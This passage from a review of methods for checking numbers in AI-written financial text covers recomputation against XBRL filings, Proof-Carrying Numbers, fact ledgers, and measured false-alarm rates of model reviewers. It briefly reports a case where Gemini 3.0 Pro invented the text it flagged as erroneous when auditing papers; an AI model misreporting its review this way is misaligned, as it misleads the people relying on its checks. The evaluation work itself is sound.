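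The four false accepts on FinanceBench may not be real errors. In one, Haiku answered 20.0 and the reference answer was "approximately $20 billion". In another, it answered −3.0 and the reference answer was a fall from 24.6% to 21.6%. If these answers were right, the benchmark's labels were wrong, and VeriFin's perfect score included rejecting or abstaining on correct answers.

The judge in this table was also Claude Haiku 4.5. It accepted only 4 wrong answers on XBRLFiling but rejected nearly half of the correct ones. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the judge was given only an excerpt with the total blanked out, while FinVerify had access to the full filing. A fairer comparison would give the judge the same data and a calculator.

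FinVerify was much less useful without filed data. On TAT-QA, a question set for which it had only a table and some text, it accepted 43 wrong answers and rejected 4. Of the answers it accepted, 92.1% were correct, barely above the 90.9% of all answers that were correct. On FinQA, a similar set, it accepted 49 wrong answers and rejected 25. So the advantage of recomputation comes largely from the filed facts and the company's own formulas.

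Long answers were hard to check even with filed data. Guan and colleagues tested 357 multi-step analyses by financial agents, including the 190 wrong ones they had classified. FinVerify accepted 21 of the wrong answers, while the judge accepted 120. But FinVerify also rejected 65 correct answers and accepted only 69, while the judge rejected 12. Guan and colleagues had designed FinVerify's checks around the errors in this same set, so it would probably do worse on new analyses.

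### What filed data cannot settle

A language model still writes VeriFin's plan, and Z3 cannot detect a plan that misreads the question. If the plan took "operating expenses" to mean only selling, general and administrative expense, VeriFin would reject the correct $62,151 million and approve $27,601 million. A false accept of this kind requires the same mistake in both the plan and the answer, which is presumably why the tests found none. But language models can share misreadings, and the risk is greatest where a term has several plausible meanings.

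Some questions have more than one defensible formula. In one analysis that Guan and colleagues examined, an agent had to say how important a division was to the machinery maker Caterpillar. It divided the division's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. This was marked wrong because the dataset's answer was 17.5%, calculated by dividing by the revenue of all reportable segments. A registry can enforce one definition, but a reader may have had the other in mind.

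The filed data can also be wrong. If a company left out a digit when tagging its expenses, VeriFin would reject the correct figure and approve the wrong one. *FinVerBench* excluded companies whose XBRL data broke basic rules, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. *Herculean* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, includes an audit task in which the agent compares a reported value with the value implied by the filing's own calculation links.

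Many figures don't appear in filed data. Bing's false claims about Gap concerned adjusted margins and a sales forecast from a press release. XBRL covers the financial statements, so a program that relied on it would probably have to abstain on the figures Bing got wrong.

### Sending errors back for repair

Because VeriFin can report which facts a wrong answer contradicts, Hall and colleagues tried using its reports to repair answers. They asked the model to revise wrong answers that VeriFin had rejected. In one condition, the model received only a general request to correct the calculation. In the other, it also received VeriFin's report, which can give the filed values, the formula, and whether the answer was too high or too low. A repair counted only if the new answer was correct and passed VeriFin's check.

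| Question set | Model | General request, one try | VeriFin's report, one try | VeriFin's report, up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | Qwen3-30B | 6.5% | 46.3% | 47.7% |
| XBRLFiling | Fin-o1-8B | 26.1% | 57.0% | 69.9% |
| XBRLFiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.1% | 40.5% | 55.6% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3-30B | 0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| FinanceBench | Fin-o1-8B | 0% | 0% | 9.1% |
| FinanceBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

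The reports seem to help, as reports from a checking program did in the revision experiments by Kumar and colleagues. But Hall and colleagues tested the conditions on different sets of wrong answers, so some of the gap may come from easier questions. They call the experiment exploratory for this reason.

It also leaves out the correct answers that VeriFin rejects. In normal use, nobody would know which rejections were false alarms, so the 46 correct answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 would go back for revision along with the wrong ones. A model revising its answer to match the report might replace a correct figure with a wrong one, and VeriFin would then approve the result.

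The success rates are surprisingly low for models that receive so much help. Even after three tries, Haiku repaired only 56% of its XBRLFiling errors, although the remaining work was often just adding a few numbers. VeriFin has already calculated the correct figure, so asking a language model to try again is roundabout. A program that has 62,151 and the filed facts behind it could insert the number into the sentence itself.

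## Tying every number to a data record before it is shown

Some researchers want the software that displays the text to control which numbers reach the reader and which are marked as matching a source. They think checking finished text is the wrong place to start.

A model can still get figures wrong when it has the right data. For *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 25 times for the recent growth rates of the G7 countries. According to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), ChatGPT was right 34% of the time when they repeated the request in one conversation and 17% of the time in separate conversations. When they gave it the IMF publication that contains the figures, it was right only 14% of the time, although that result comes from five requests. In the IMF's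 own system, the model only writes a database query, and the published figure comes straight from the database.

### How Proof-Carrying Numbers works

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, sets out the approach in its most general form. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, treats a wrong number as a fault in how software presents an answer, whatever the model "knows". The protocol has four steps:

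1. **Retrieve the records.** A program finds the data that bear on the user's question and returns them as claim records. Each record has an identifier, an indicator (such as GDP growth), an entity, a period, a value, a unit and notes such as the dataset version.
2. **Tag the numbers.** The model writes its answer and wraps each number in a tag that names a record. Solatorio calls the result a claim-bound token.
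3. **Compare.** A fixed program looks up the record and compares its value with the number in the tag.
4. **Display.** The renderer, the program that puts the text on the screen, adds a mark or leaves it off.

A number that matches its record is "verified" and gets a badge that shows the source on hover. A tagged number that fails the comparison is "flagged" and gets a warning. A number without a tag is "bare" and appears as ordinary text. Only the renderer assigns marks, so the model cannot approve its own figure by writing a tick beside it. Comparing with a fixed program also avoids a problem that *Beyond fabrication* raises, that trained checkers would themselves need checking.

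The comparison can follow four rules. An application chooses which ones to allow, and a number has to pass only one of them.

| Rule | The displayed number passes if | Example for Apple's operating expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | it equals the recorded value | $62,151,000,000 |
| Rounded | it and the recorded value round to the same number | $62.2 billion, if the record is in billions and the rule allows one decimal |
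| Alias | it equals the recorded value once multiplied by an approved scale, such as a million | $62,151 million |
| Tolerance | it is within a set distance of the recorded value and comes with a word such as "about" | about $62 billion, if the rule allows 1% |

### The Philippine and Apple figures

In Solatorio's main example, the record gives the Philippines' GDP growth in 2024 as 5.7%. If the application allows rounding to one decimal, a tagged 5.7 passes and a tagged 6 fails. If it allows rounding to a whole number, the tagged 6 also passes. An untagged 5.7 gets no verification mark, even though it is correct.

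The whole-number rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, so it would also accept a displayed 6.4, or anything else from 5.5 to just under 6.5. A stricter rule would compare the displayed number with the rounded record and accept only 6. Solatorio's introduction uses 6% as an example of a wrong figure that could erode trust, so the same claim can count as an error or as verified depending on the rule.

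For Apple, the record would hold the entity (Apple Inc.), the indicator (total operating expenses), the period (fiscal 2025), the value (62,151,000,000) and the unit (US dollars). With an invented identifier, the model's sentence would be:

Operating expenses rose 8.2% to $⟨apple-opex-2025: 62,151⟩ million.

Under the alias rule, 62,151 times a million equals the recorded value, so the renderer marks the figure as verified. The renderer would flag the transposed $61,251 million. But that figure is only 1.4% too low, so "about $61,251 million" would pass if the application allowed a 2% tolerance.

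The 8.2% would get no mark, because Solatorio leaves ratios and other derived values to future work. The Philippine growth rate gets a mark only because the World Bank's database stores growth rates directly.

As written, the alias rule also has a gap because it accepts any approved scale that makes the numbers match, without checking it against the word on the page. If the tag covers only the digits, "$62,151 billion" would pass as long as "million" is on the approved list. Because the rules compare only numbers, "Operating expenses fell 8.2% to $62,151 million" would carry the same badge as the true sentence.

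### Guarantees without an experiment

Solatorio proves several theorems about the protocol. Every verified number matches some record under the allowed rules. Every correctly tagged number that matches its record gets a mark. A number never gets a mark if it has no tag, if its tag is for a record that does not exist, or if the comparison fails. Allowing an extra rule can add marks but cannot remove any.

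Each proof takes a sentence or two, because the theorems mostly restate how the verifier works. It marks a number only when it finds a match, so every marked number has a match. The theorems are still useful to developers, who can test whether a program has these properties. But they hold only if the program has no bugs, and they don't establish how many numbers a model will tag or how many marked sentences will be true.

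Those questions need an experiment, and the paper reports none. Solatorio writes that "early experiments suggest" models can learn to tag numbers with reasonable recall, but gives no figures. The appendix contains one demonstration, which ended in a false alarm. The World Bank's database returned a Philippine growth rate of 5.69201612823412%, the model wrote 5.69%, and the renderer flagged it because the demonstration used the exact rule. A rounding rule would have accepted the number.

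Solatorio acknowledges other limits. If the model tags few of its numbers, most appear without a mark and the system may seem unreliable. A mark shows that a number matches the chosen source, which may be wrong. Readers may take a mark beside one number as approval of the whole answer. Statistical agencies might decline to supply records for fear of being held liable.

### From slots to symbolic references

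The idea of not letting the writer supply the figures is much older than language models. In a slot template, a person writes the sentence once and a program fills in the blanks. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses one for share prices. Code calculates the percentage change in a closing price, and a simple rule chooses "increase" or "decrease". A similar template for Apple would calculate the 8.2% and choose the word "rose" from the two totals, which Proof-Carrying Numbers cannot yet do. However, a language model then summarises the finished share-price sentences, and nothing ensures that it copies their numbers correctly.

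Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that careful templates give strict guarantees, but object that they take a lot of work, suit only one subject and can sound robotic. Their method, SymGen, which produced the linked basketball summaries described earlier, has a language model write the template. The model receives the data as a list of named fields and writes a field's name wherever a value belongs. A program then replaces each name with its value. For example, the model might write "Operating expenses rose to" followed by the name of the field for Apple's 2025 total, so it never has to copy the digits.

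Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 basketball summaries by GPT-3.5 and 20 by GPT-4. The references pointed to the right field 99.8% and 99.5% of the time, respectively. A program that searched the data for each value after the text was written found the right field only 35% and 46% of the time, since the same number often appears in many fields. This is good evidence for recording a number's source during writing. The check didn't measure how many numbers the models wrote without a reference.

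Using references lowered the quality of the answers somewhat. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers when it wrote normally but only 21 with references. GPT-4 went from 30 to 28, or to 29 if it wrote a normal answer first and added the references afterwards. These are old models, and the gap was already small for the stronger one. Occasionally a reference pointed to a field that didn't exist, and the program printed "undefined". An editor is more likely to notice that than a plausible wrong figure.

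### Letting the model write the formula

SymGen also lets the model put a calculation inside a reference, such as adding the scores from two quarters to get a half-time score. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this on 200 school arithmetic problems after replacing one number in each with a large random one. GPT-4 solved 64% by reasoning in ordinary text, 75% with SymGen and 80% by writing a separate program. On the original problems, which had small numbers, all three methods scored 95%. Company accounts contain many large numbers, so the altered problems are probably the better guide to how these methods would perform on financial text.

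Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, apply the same idea to whole papers. Their system labels every number that the analysis code produces. When the model writes up the results, it must link each number to a label or give a formula that combines labelled values, with a short explanation. A program calculates the result and lists the formula in an appendix. For Apple's growth rate, the formula would be:

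(62,151 − 57,467) / 57,467 × 100 = 8.15

If the model lacks a value, it must write a placeholder, which stops the whole run. A reader can trace each number through a table to the line of code that produced it.

A traceable number can still support a wrong conclusion. Ifargan and colleagues let an earlier version of the system, without the links, choose its own research questions, and found major errors in two of the ten papers it wrote. In one, the analysis was correct but the model drew conclusions that went beyond it. In the other, the analysis was wrong. Links would have made these papers easier to examine but would not have prevented either error.

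*CIFQA* (2026) gives the model less freedom. Developers write the code for interest, day counts and tax in advance, and the model only interprets the question, plans the steps and phrases the answer. That removes arithmetic errors, but the model can still misread the question.

### Ledgers of facts

Several systems from 2026 build a ledger, a fixed list of facts with their sources, before the model writes anything. The ledger in *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest because it stores whole claims as well as numbers. Each entry holds the figures, their source, the direction of the effect and how strongly the text may state it. A program prints these parts, and the language model writes only the sentences that connect them.

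One example comes from brain scans of people with and without obesity. The analysis found 10,041 differences in brain connections between the groups, but only 8 remained after it accounted for body mass index. Reporting only the first number would be accurate but misleading. The ledger links the two numbers and forbids phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

Fan and colleagues compared the ledger with six other methods. The table shows two of these, free text and a template whose slots the model fills. The second column shows how much the numbers overlap between repeated reports on the same brain-scan data. The other two columns are about summaries of clinical trials.

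| Method | Same numbers across runs | Reports with a reversed direction | Harmful invented results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 32% | 14 of 117 | about 5.9% |
| Slots filled by the model | 61% | 17 of 119 | about 2.5% |
| Ledger fixed in advance | 98.5% | 0 of 116 | none found |

The slot template was no better than free text at keeping directions right, so it matters who chooses the contents of the slots. The ledger made no direction errors, as expected, because a program printed the direction that people had already recorded in the dataset. This shows that the ledger preserves a correct direction, and a program could supply one for Apple by comparing two totals. Agreement across runs is not evidence of accuracy, because a ledger with a wrong number would repeat it every time.

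The experiment also gives some support to checking before the text is finished. A method that wrote a draft, checked it and revised it took 295 seconds per brain-scan report, compared with 77 seconds for the ledger. FActScore, which splits a text into facts and has a model judge each one, gave the ledger's reports the lowest average score of all seven methods. In one trial, FActScore gave a perfect score to a free-text report that reversed the result, because all the report's numbers appeared in the evidence.

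Agand (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector*, builds a ledger of facts from company filings. A fixed program reads the tables, and a language model proposes facts from the surrounding text, each with a supporting quotation. Checks then test whether the quotation, number and label fit the source. They rejected 754 of the 2,541 proposed facts, or 30%. To answer a question, a model writes a short program that uses the ledger.

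Wrong answers containing a number with no basis in the evidence fell from 4.1% of answers to 1.2%, or from seven answers to two if there were 171 questions, as the published percentages imply. The share of exactly right answers rose only from 39% to 49%. Another 85 or so answers were marked wrong, although they contained either numbers based on the evidence or no numbers at all. Some of these may be correct answers in a different format, but many came from missing evidence or faulty programs. Only 69% of the programs ran at the first attempt.

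Systems that write research papers score higher, but on an easier test. In *ScientistOne* (2026), the model tags each sentence that contains a number with a line of the experiment log. A program then compared 639 numbers with their tagged lines, and 627 (98.1%) matched. Most of the 12 that failed, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", were not experimental results. But the check allowed a deviation of 5%, enough to pass Apple's transposed digits. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes AI agents that stored 46 values, each with a working link to a raw data file. An independent recalculation closely reproduced 44 of them but matched the other two only to within about a factor of ten.

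### Figures that no database holds

All these systems depend on someone having recorded the figure. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how often that fails. They trained Google's Gemma models to write a question for Data Commons, a collection of more than 250 billion public data points, beside each statistic in an answer. Only 23% to 24% of the questions got a reply, mainly because Data Commons lacked the dataset. The returned figures were right about 58% of the time, compared with 5% to 17% for the models' own figures. The database therefore helped a lot, but a badge on every returned figure would often have been misleading.

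In a second design, Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro whole tables from Data Commons. The model quoted figures correctly 99% of the time, but only 72% to 76% of the conclusions it drew from them were correct. Only 24% to 29% of its answers used any of the data.

Company accounts are better covered than public statistics as a whole, because US companies have to file them. Coverage is still poor for figures outside the financial statements, such as Gap's adjusted margins.

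Solatorio replies that a missing mark is itself a warning. Bing's invented 5.9% operating margin would have appeared without a mark, and a careful reader would have known to look it up. That is better than a page on which every number looks equally reliable. But the correct adjusted margin of 3.9% would also have had no mark, so the reader could not have told which was wrong. If 50 of a report's 200 figures had marks, the reader would still need to check the other 150.

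Nobody has yet tested whether readers treat a missing mark as a warning, and Solatorio lists this as future work. They may not, since the links in the study of basketball summaries made people more confident without helping them find errors. The system in *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) acts on unmatched numbers itself instead of leaving the decision to the reader. It rejects a paper if a number in the abstract, experiments or results matches no recorded value, and replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with visible placeholders.

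That rule would be too strict for an outside analyst, who often has to use figures that no public database contains. It would suit a company writing its own earnings release much better. Gap's accountants had to calculate the adjusted margins before publication, so the company could have created a record for each one.

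## Do reviewers find wrong numbers without flagging correct ones?

Many figures have no data record to check them against, so a person or a language model still has to review them. A good reviewer flags the wrong figures without flagging correct ones. Researchers who report only recall, the share of wrong figures flagged, don't measure how often reviewers flag correct ones. A reviewer who flagged every figure in an earnings report would have 100% recall but wouldn't help an editor find the errors.

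People who trust model judges or expert readers think a reviewer who understands accounts can tell a real error from a harmless oddity. Supporters of fixed rules doubt that a reviewer can do this consistently enough to be useful.

### When errors are rare

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct figures that a reviewer flags. Even a low rate causes trouble when errors are rare, because there are so many correct figures to flag. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 figures, finds 90% of the wrong ones and flags 5% of the correct ones. If few of the figures are wrong, the reviewer will flag nearly 500 correct ones.

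| Share of figures that are wrong | Errors flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. If p is the share of figures that are wrong, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the precision of the "error" verdicts is:

Precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

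When 1% of figures are wrong, this reviewer would have to flag fewer than about 0.9% of the correct ones for most of its flags to be right. The same reviewer therefore becomes less useful as the models that write the reports improve. Precision measured in experiments can also mislead, because researchers usually plant far more errors than a real report contains. Recall and the false-alarm rate are better guides because neither depends directly on how common errors are.

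### Fourteen model runs on company accounts

In *FinVerBench*, Silu Panda measured how often models detect wrong numbers and how often they flag correct ones, using the 10-K filings of 43 large US companies in the S&P 500 index. Each case contains a simplified balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement. A program left some cases unchanged and altered one number in each of the others by 0.5% to 20%. Some changes broke a sum within a statement, and others made two statements inconsistent, for example on net income. The models had to classify the numbers in each case as consistent or inconsistent.

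Panda completed runs with 14 models on 105 cases, of which 43 were clean and 62 had an error.

| Model | Errors found | Clean cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |

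Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the clean cases, and seven of those gave the same answer to every case. The middle column alone makes them look like excellent reviewers.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that raised no false alarms. Two newer models from the same company, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged everything. Panda ran those two with the default settings of a command-line tool, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer who switches to a newer judge can't assume the false-alarm rate will stay the same.

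Forty-three clean cases are also too few to show that Claude Sonnet 4 rarely raises false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs up to 8.2%. If the true rate were 8.2% and a company checked 1,000 sets of statements, 20 of which had an error, the model would raise about 80 false alarms, four times the number of real errors. The results are also consistent with a true rate of zero, in which case every flag would be right.

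### Decimals that gave the errors away

The perfect recall was partly an artifact of how the program changed the numbers. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which looks odd in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's explanations described such decimals as suspicious.

Panda therefore rounded the altered figures to match the rest of the statement and ran the model again. The model's recall fell from 100% to 79.0%, or 49 of the 62 errors, and it still raised no false alarms. Qwen3 235B's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's did not change. Panda did not repeat the test with the other 11 models.

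The 79.0% is the better estimate of how Claude Sonnet 4 would do on a real document, but it may still be too high. The model's training data probably included SEC filings, as Panda acknowledges, so it may have remembered some of the true figures. It could not do that with results published after its training.

### A checklist for incomplete statements

Much of the trouble came from the prompt, the instructions given to each model. It listed sums to check, including whether cash, accounts receivable and inventory add up to total current assets. At most companies they don't, because current assets also include items such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified statements left out.

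GPT-4.1 flagged an error in Cisco's clean statements because the three visible items added up to $18.2 billion and the reported total was $35.0 billion. Its arithmetic was right, but the missing $16.8 billion was in items that the statement did not show. The same thing would happen with a table that listed Apple's research expense of $34,550 million and its total operating expenses of $62,151 million but omitted the other expense line.

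Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 similarly flagged a real difference between the visible numbers that was not an error. To avoid these, the model needed to recognise that it couldn't check the total from what it had been given, and a calculator would not have helped with that. It did describe Berkshire Hathaway's statements, one of only two clean cases it accepted, as consistent "within the level of detail given".

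Panda wrote a second prompt that warns the model not to treat the visible items as complete, but has not yet used it to compare the models, so it is unclear how many of the false alarms a better prompt would remove. It might not remove all of them, since MiniMax M2.5 flagged every clean case even with two shorter prompts that had no checklist, while Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none with the checklist.

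Other experiments show that a reviewer's verdicts depend on how the question is asked. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* compares a prompt that asks for all kinds of error at once with one that asks for a single kind at a time. Averaged over five model set-ups, asking for one kind at a time raised recall from 28% to 37% but cut precision from 37% to 16%. Narrower questions seem to produce more findings, both correct and incorrect.

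Telling a model how many errors to expect can make its review worse. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes a passage with four grammatical errors in which GPT-4o found only one. When the prompt implied that there were six, GPT-4o reported exactly six, but five were trivial or not errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors in another passage, but only two when the prompt implied that there were two. These cases involve grammar and were chosen to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how often it would happen with figures. Still, a prompt such as "Find the three wrong numbers in this report" is a bad idea.

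A model may even invent the text it flags as wrong. Gemini 3.0 Pro did this in *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) when asked to find planted errors in batches of academic papers.

### Fifteen rules or thirty

Fixed rules avoid the problem of wording but are still limited by missing lines. Panda also wrote a program that checks 15 relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. It found 52.8% of the full set of 1,942 planted errors and raised no false alarms on the 43 clean cases.

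Whether the program caught an error depended mainly on which number had changed. It found every error that made two statements disagree about net income or cash, because it had rules linking those figures. It found only 31% of the errors in sums within a statement and 14% of the errors in comparisons between years. When no rule covered a number, the program was no more likely to catch a 20% error than a 0.5% error.

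Panda's setup guaranteed that there would be no false alarms. Panda chose relationships that held exactly in the clean data, dropped companies whose data were inconsistent, and filled in some missing totals by subtraction. A program run on filings that hadn't been prepared this way would probably raise some false alarms. The perfect score shows that the rules suited the data, and the 52.8% is more informative.

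Extending the program to 30 rules raised its recall to 100% but also made it flag every clean case. One of the added rules required capital expenditure to equal all the cash spent on investing. The two numbers differ for any company that also buys another business or sells investments, in some cases by more than 1,000%.

The 30 rules didn't really find the other half of the errors. Every set of statements broke at least one rule before anyone changed a number, so the program would have flagged them all anyway. It mistakenly treated a partial list as complete, as GPT-4.1 did with Cisco's current assets.

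Loosening the rules doesn't solve the problem either. A tolerance wide enough to allow a difference of 1,000% would also allow nearly any error. Even on the original 15 rules, allowing a difference of 5% cut recall to 21.5%.

A better solution is to give the program the missing lines, which VeriFin gets from a company's calculation links. With all the components of Cisco's current assets, a rule could check their sum exactly. If a filing doesn't supply the full list, the program should abstain.

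### GPT-4o and two finance students

Panda's cases contain only numbers. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* presents FinED-Bench, a test that uses 973 complete documents, mainly in Chinese, such as research reports, contracts and prospectuses. The documents contain 4,123 planted errors, which GPT-4o generated and five financial experts checked.

The errors fall into three groups. General-knowledge errors include impossible dates, such as 31 April. Financial-knowledge errors include wrong terms and units. Reasoning errors are faulty calculations and contradictions, such as a growth rate given as 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in the table.

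The main score is F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only if both are high. A reviewer with a precision of 90% and a recall of 10% gets an F1 of 18%, although the simple average is 50%. GPT-4o scored 48.3%, the best of the models in the main test, while people scored 63.6% with a very different balance of precision and recall.

| Error type | GPT-4o, precision | GPT-4o, recall | People, precision | People, recall |
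|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 39% | 79% | 83% | 61% |
| Financial knowledge | 43% | 52% | 85% | 45% |
| Financial reasoning | 28% | 57% | 85% | 44% |

GPT-4o found more errors of every type than people did, but most of its flags were wrong. For every 100 reasoning errors, it would find 57 and raise about 144 false alarms. People would find 44 and raise about 8.

GPT-4o did even worse on the errors most closely related to wrong figures. It found 60% of the cases in which two parts of a document gave different numbers, but only 9% of the mismatches it flagged were real. For calculation errors, its recall was 22% and its precision was 6%. It did much better on units, finding 90% of the wrong ones with a precision of 74%.

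The scoring somewhat understates precision. To get credit, a reviewer had to identify both the sentence and the type of error. When a document measured waste incineration in "square meters per day", GPT-4o flagged the phrase but called it a formatting error, so it got no credit, even though an editor would have found the flag useful. The documents may also have contained unlabelled errors, and finding one would have counted as a false alarm. Other flags were wrong. For example, GPT-4o flagged a correct year, in a reference to a company's first-quarter report for 2025, as an impossible date.

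GPT-4o also had an advantage over the other models because it had written the planted errors and helped filter out unsuitable ones. An error it failed to recognise was less likely to end up in the test.

The human result is a poor guide to what experts can do, because the reviewers were two second-year finance students, who read 100 of the documents. Experienced accountants might do better, though the spreadsheet experiments described earlier give little reason to expect them to find every error. The students showed that people can keep false alarms low in long documents, but they missed more than half of the reasoning errors.

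F1 depends on how common errors are, and it can rank a useless reviewer above a useful one. In *FinVerBench*, where 62 of the 105 cases had an error, the models that flagged every case had an F1 of 74%. The program with 15 rules had an F1 of only 68%, although all its flags were correct.

### Newer models and extra training

The models in this test are old. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* came out in 2026 but ran the GPT models in May 2025. It also tested GPT-5 on a smaller set of 56 English documents with 198 errors, where GPT-5 had a precision of 57%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 53.4%.

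That is probably an improvement on GPT-4o, mostly in precision. The two sets seem about equally difficult, since Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 43% on the Chinese documents and 45% on the English ones. But GPT-5 still missed half the errors, and newer models have since replaced it. There isn't yet a result for the latest models on a large set of clean financial documents.

Training a model for the task can help. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 18,000 passages, slightly more than half of them error-free, and its F1 on the Chinese documents rose from 43% to 54%. The error-free passages may be important because they let a model learn when to flag nothing. But the planted errors in the training passages and the test came from the same procedure, so the gain may be smaller on errors that people make.

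### Which invented figures a program can detect

Fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised examples, can also make a model worse at numbers. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, to write in the style of financial reports. They then asked it to summarise 240 short texts, 80 of them from real 10-K filings. Half of the texts contained no amounts of money.

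A program found invented amounts in 82.5% of the fine-tuned model's summaries. When Li and Liu added training on financial questions and calculations, the rate rose to 90.8%. (Their abstract gives 98%, but the counts in the paper are 218 out of 240.) The calculation training improved the model's arithmetic but didn't teach it when to leave a number out.

In one case, the source reported that data-centre revenue had risen 142%. The original model repeated this correctly, but the fine-tuned model gave growth of 13% and revenue of "USD 1.3 billion", an amount that appeared nowhere in the source.

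Li and Liu sorted such errors by how hard they are to detect. Two people labelled a sample of the summaries to test the program. The table covers the cases where both agreed.

| Invented content | Example | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 1 of 88 (1%) | 7 of 54 (13%) |
| Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 34 of 73 (47%) | 2 of 53 (4%) |
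| Claim without an amount | "maintained stable debt levels" | 16 of 35 (46%) | 9 of 75 (12%) |

Amounts with a currency are easy to detect because a program can search for the symbol or abbreviation. The program missed nearly half of the other two kinds. Li and Liu put invented percentages in the hardest group, so a false growth rate like the 13% above is harder to catch than the false revenue figure beside it.

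Some invented figures appeared in many summaries. "USD 1011 million" was in half of the summaries by the model with calculation training, whatever the source was about. A program can find such a figure without consulting the sources by looking for the same amount in unrelated summaries. This works only when a model repeats invented figures that often, and a larger model may produce false figures that fit the company better.

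The share of flags that are right depends on how often the model makes errors. The original model almost never invented an amount, yet the program flagged 15 of its 240 summaries. In 14 of these, the model had correctly copied figures from a 10-K, and the program flagged them because of how the model wrote them. Nearly all the flags on the original model were therefore false alarms, while most of the same program's flags on the fine-tuned models appear to have been right.

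### Where fixed rules have the advantage

The best published combination of high recall and few false alarms comes from *FormaFin* (2026), in which a small trained language model turns a clause into a formula. A program compares the formula's result with another model's answer and flags the answer if they differ. This method caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the wrong answers, depending on which model wrote them, and flagged about 5% of the correct ones.

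For 89% of the questions, two separately generated formulas provably agreed. On these, the program flagged at most 0.8% of the correct answers and still caught at least 94.4% of the wrong ones. If 1% of answers were wrong and the program caught 95% of them, reducing false flags from 5% to 0.8% of correct answers would raise the share of flags that were right from 16% to 55%. The remaining 11% of the questions would need another check.

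High precision alone is not enough to recommend a method. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes an automatic check of claims in AI-written investment memos. Human reviewers agreed with 188 of the 200 rejections they examined (94%). But the paper has unfilled placeholders where the results for accepted claims should be, so readers can't tell how many errors the check missed.

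Fixed rules are therefore the stronger choice when a program has every item a rule needs, but they are unsuitable when it must guess at missing lines, as the 30-rule program shows. A model judge may still be worth using for text and figures that no rule covers, since Claude Sonnet 4 found more errors than the 15 rules did without raising a false alarm. There is no reason in this evidence to trust a judge that hasn't been tested on clean documents with the same prompt and model version. Whether expert readers are worth using also remains unknown, because the only people in these comparisons were students.

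A company can do that testing itself by running the judge on past reports it knows are correct. If the judge flags none of about 300 such reports, the company can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than 1% of correct reports.

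## Does a figure that matches its source mean what the sentence says?

A figure can match its source exactly and still be the wrong one. A digit search would accept $27,601 million as Apple's total operating expenses, and a hurried editor doing the same search could too, although the number comes from the row for selling, general and administrative expense.

How much this matters depends on how often language models make such mistakes. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) set out to measure that frequency in *NumTrace*.

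### Separate verdicts on value and binding

NumTrace, published in October, is a set of 540 questions about 2,163 documents from the SEC's filing database. Of these questions, 120 are about financial statements and 200 are about deferred compensation, which is pay that executives will receive later. The other 220 are about Form 13F, a quarterly report in which large investment managers list their shareholdings.

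Programs following 216 written rules extracted the reference answers and their bindings from a fixed copy of the filings. For financial statements, the programs took the values from XBRL data and located each value in the filing's text.

A programmer who had not seen the code or the answers then wrote a new program from the written rules. It gave the same result for 443 of 444 sampled answers, and the one difference was the spelling of a name. This is good evidence that the code follows the rules, but not that the rules are right. A financial analyst checked 853 answers in an early version of the benchmark, before the team corrected the mistakes, and judged 99.2% right on value alone but only 96.1% right overall. Most of the benchmark's own errors were therefore about what a number meant.

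The models search the filings and write a short report with citations. A scoring program gives each numerical claim in the report three verdicts:

- **Value:** Do the digits match the cited number? If the figure is a calculation, do its inputs match their sources, and is the arithmetic right?
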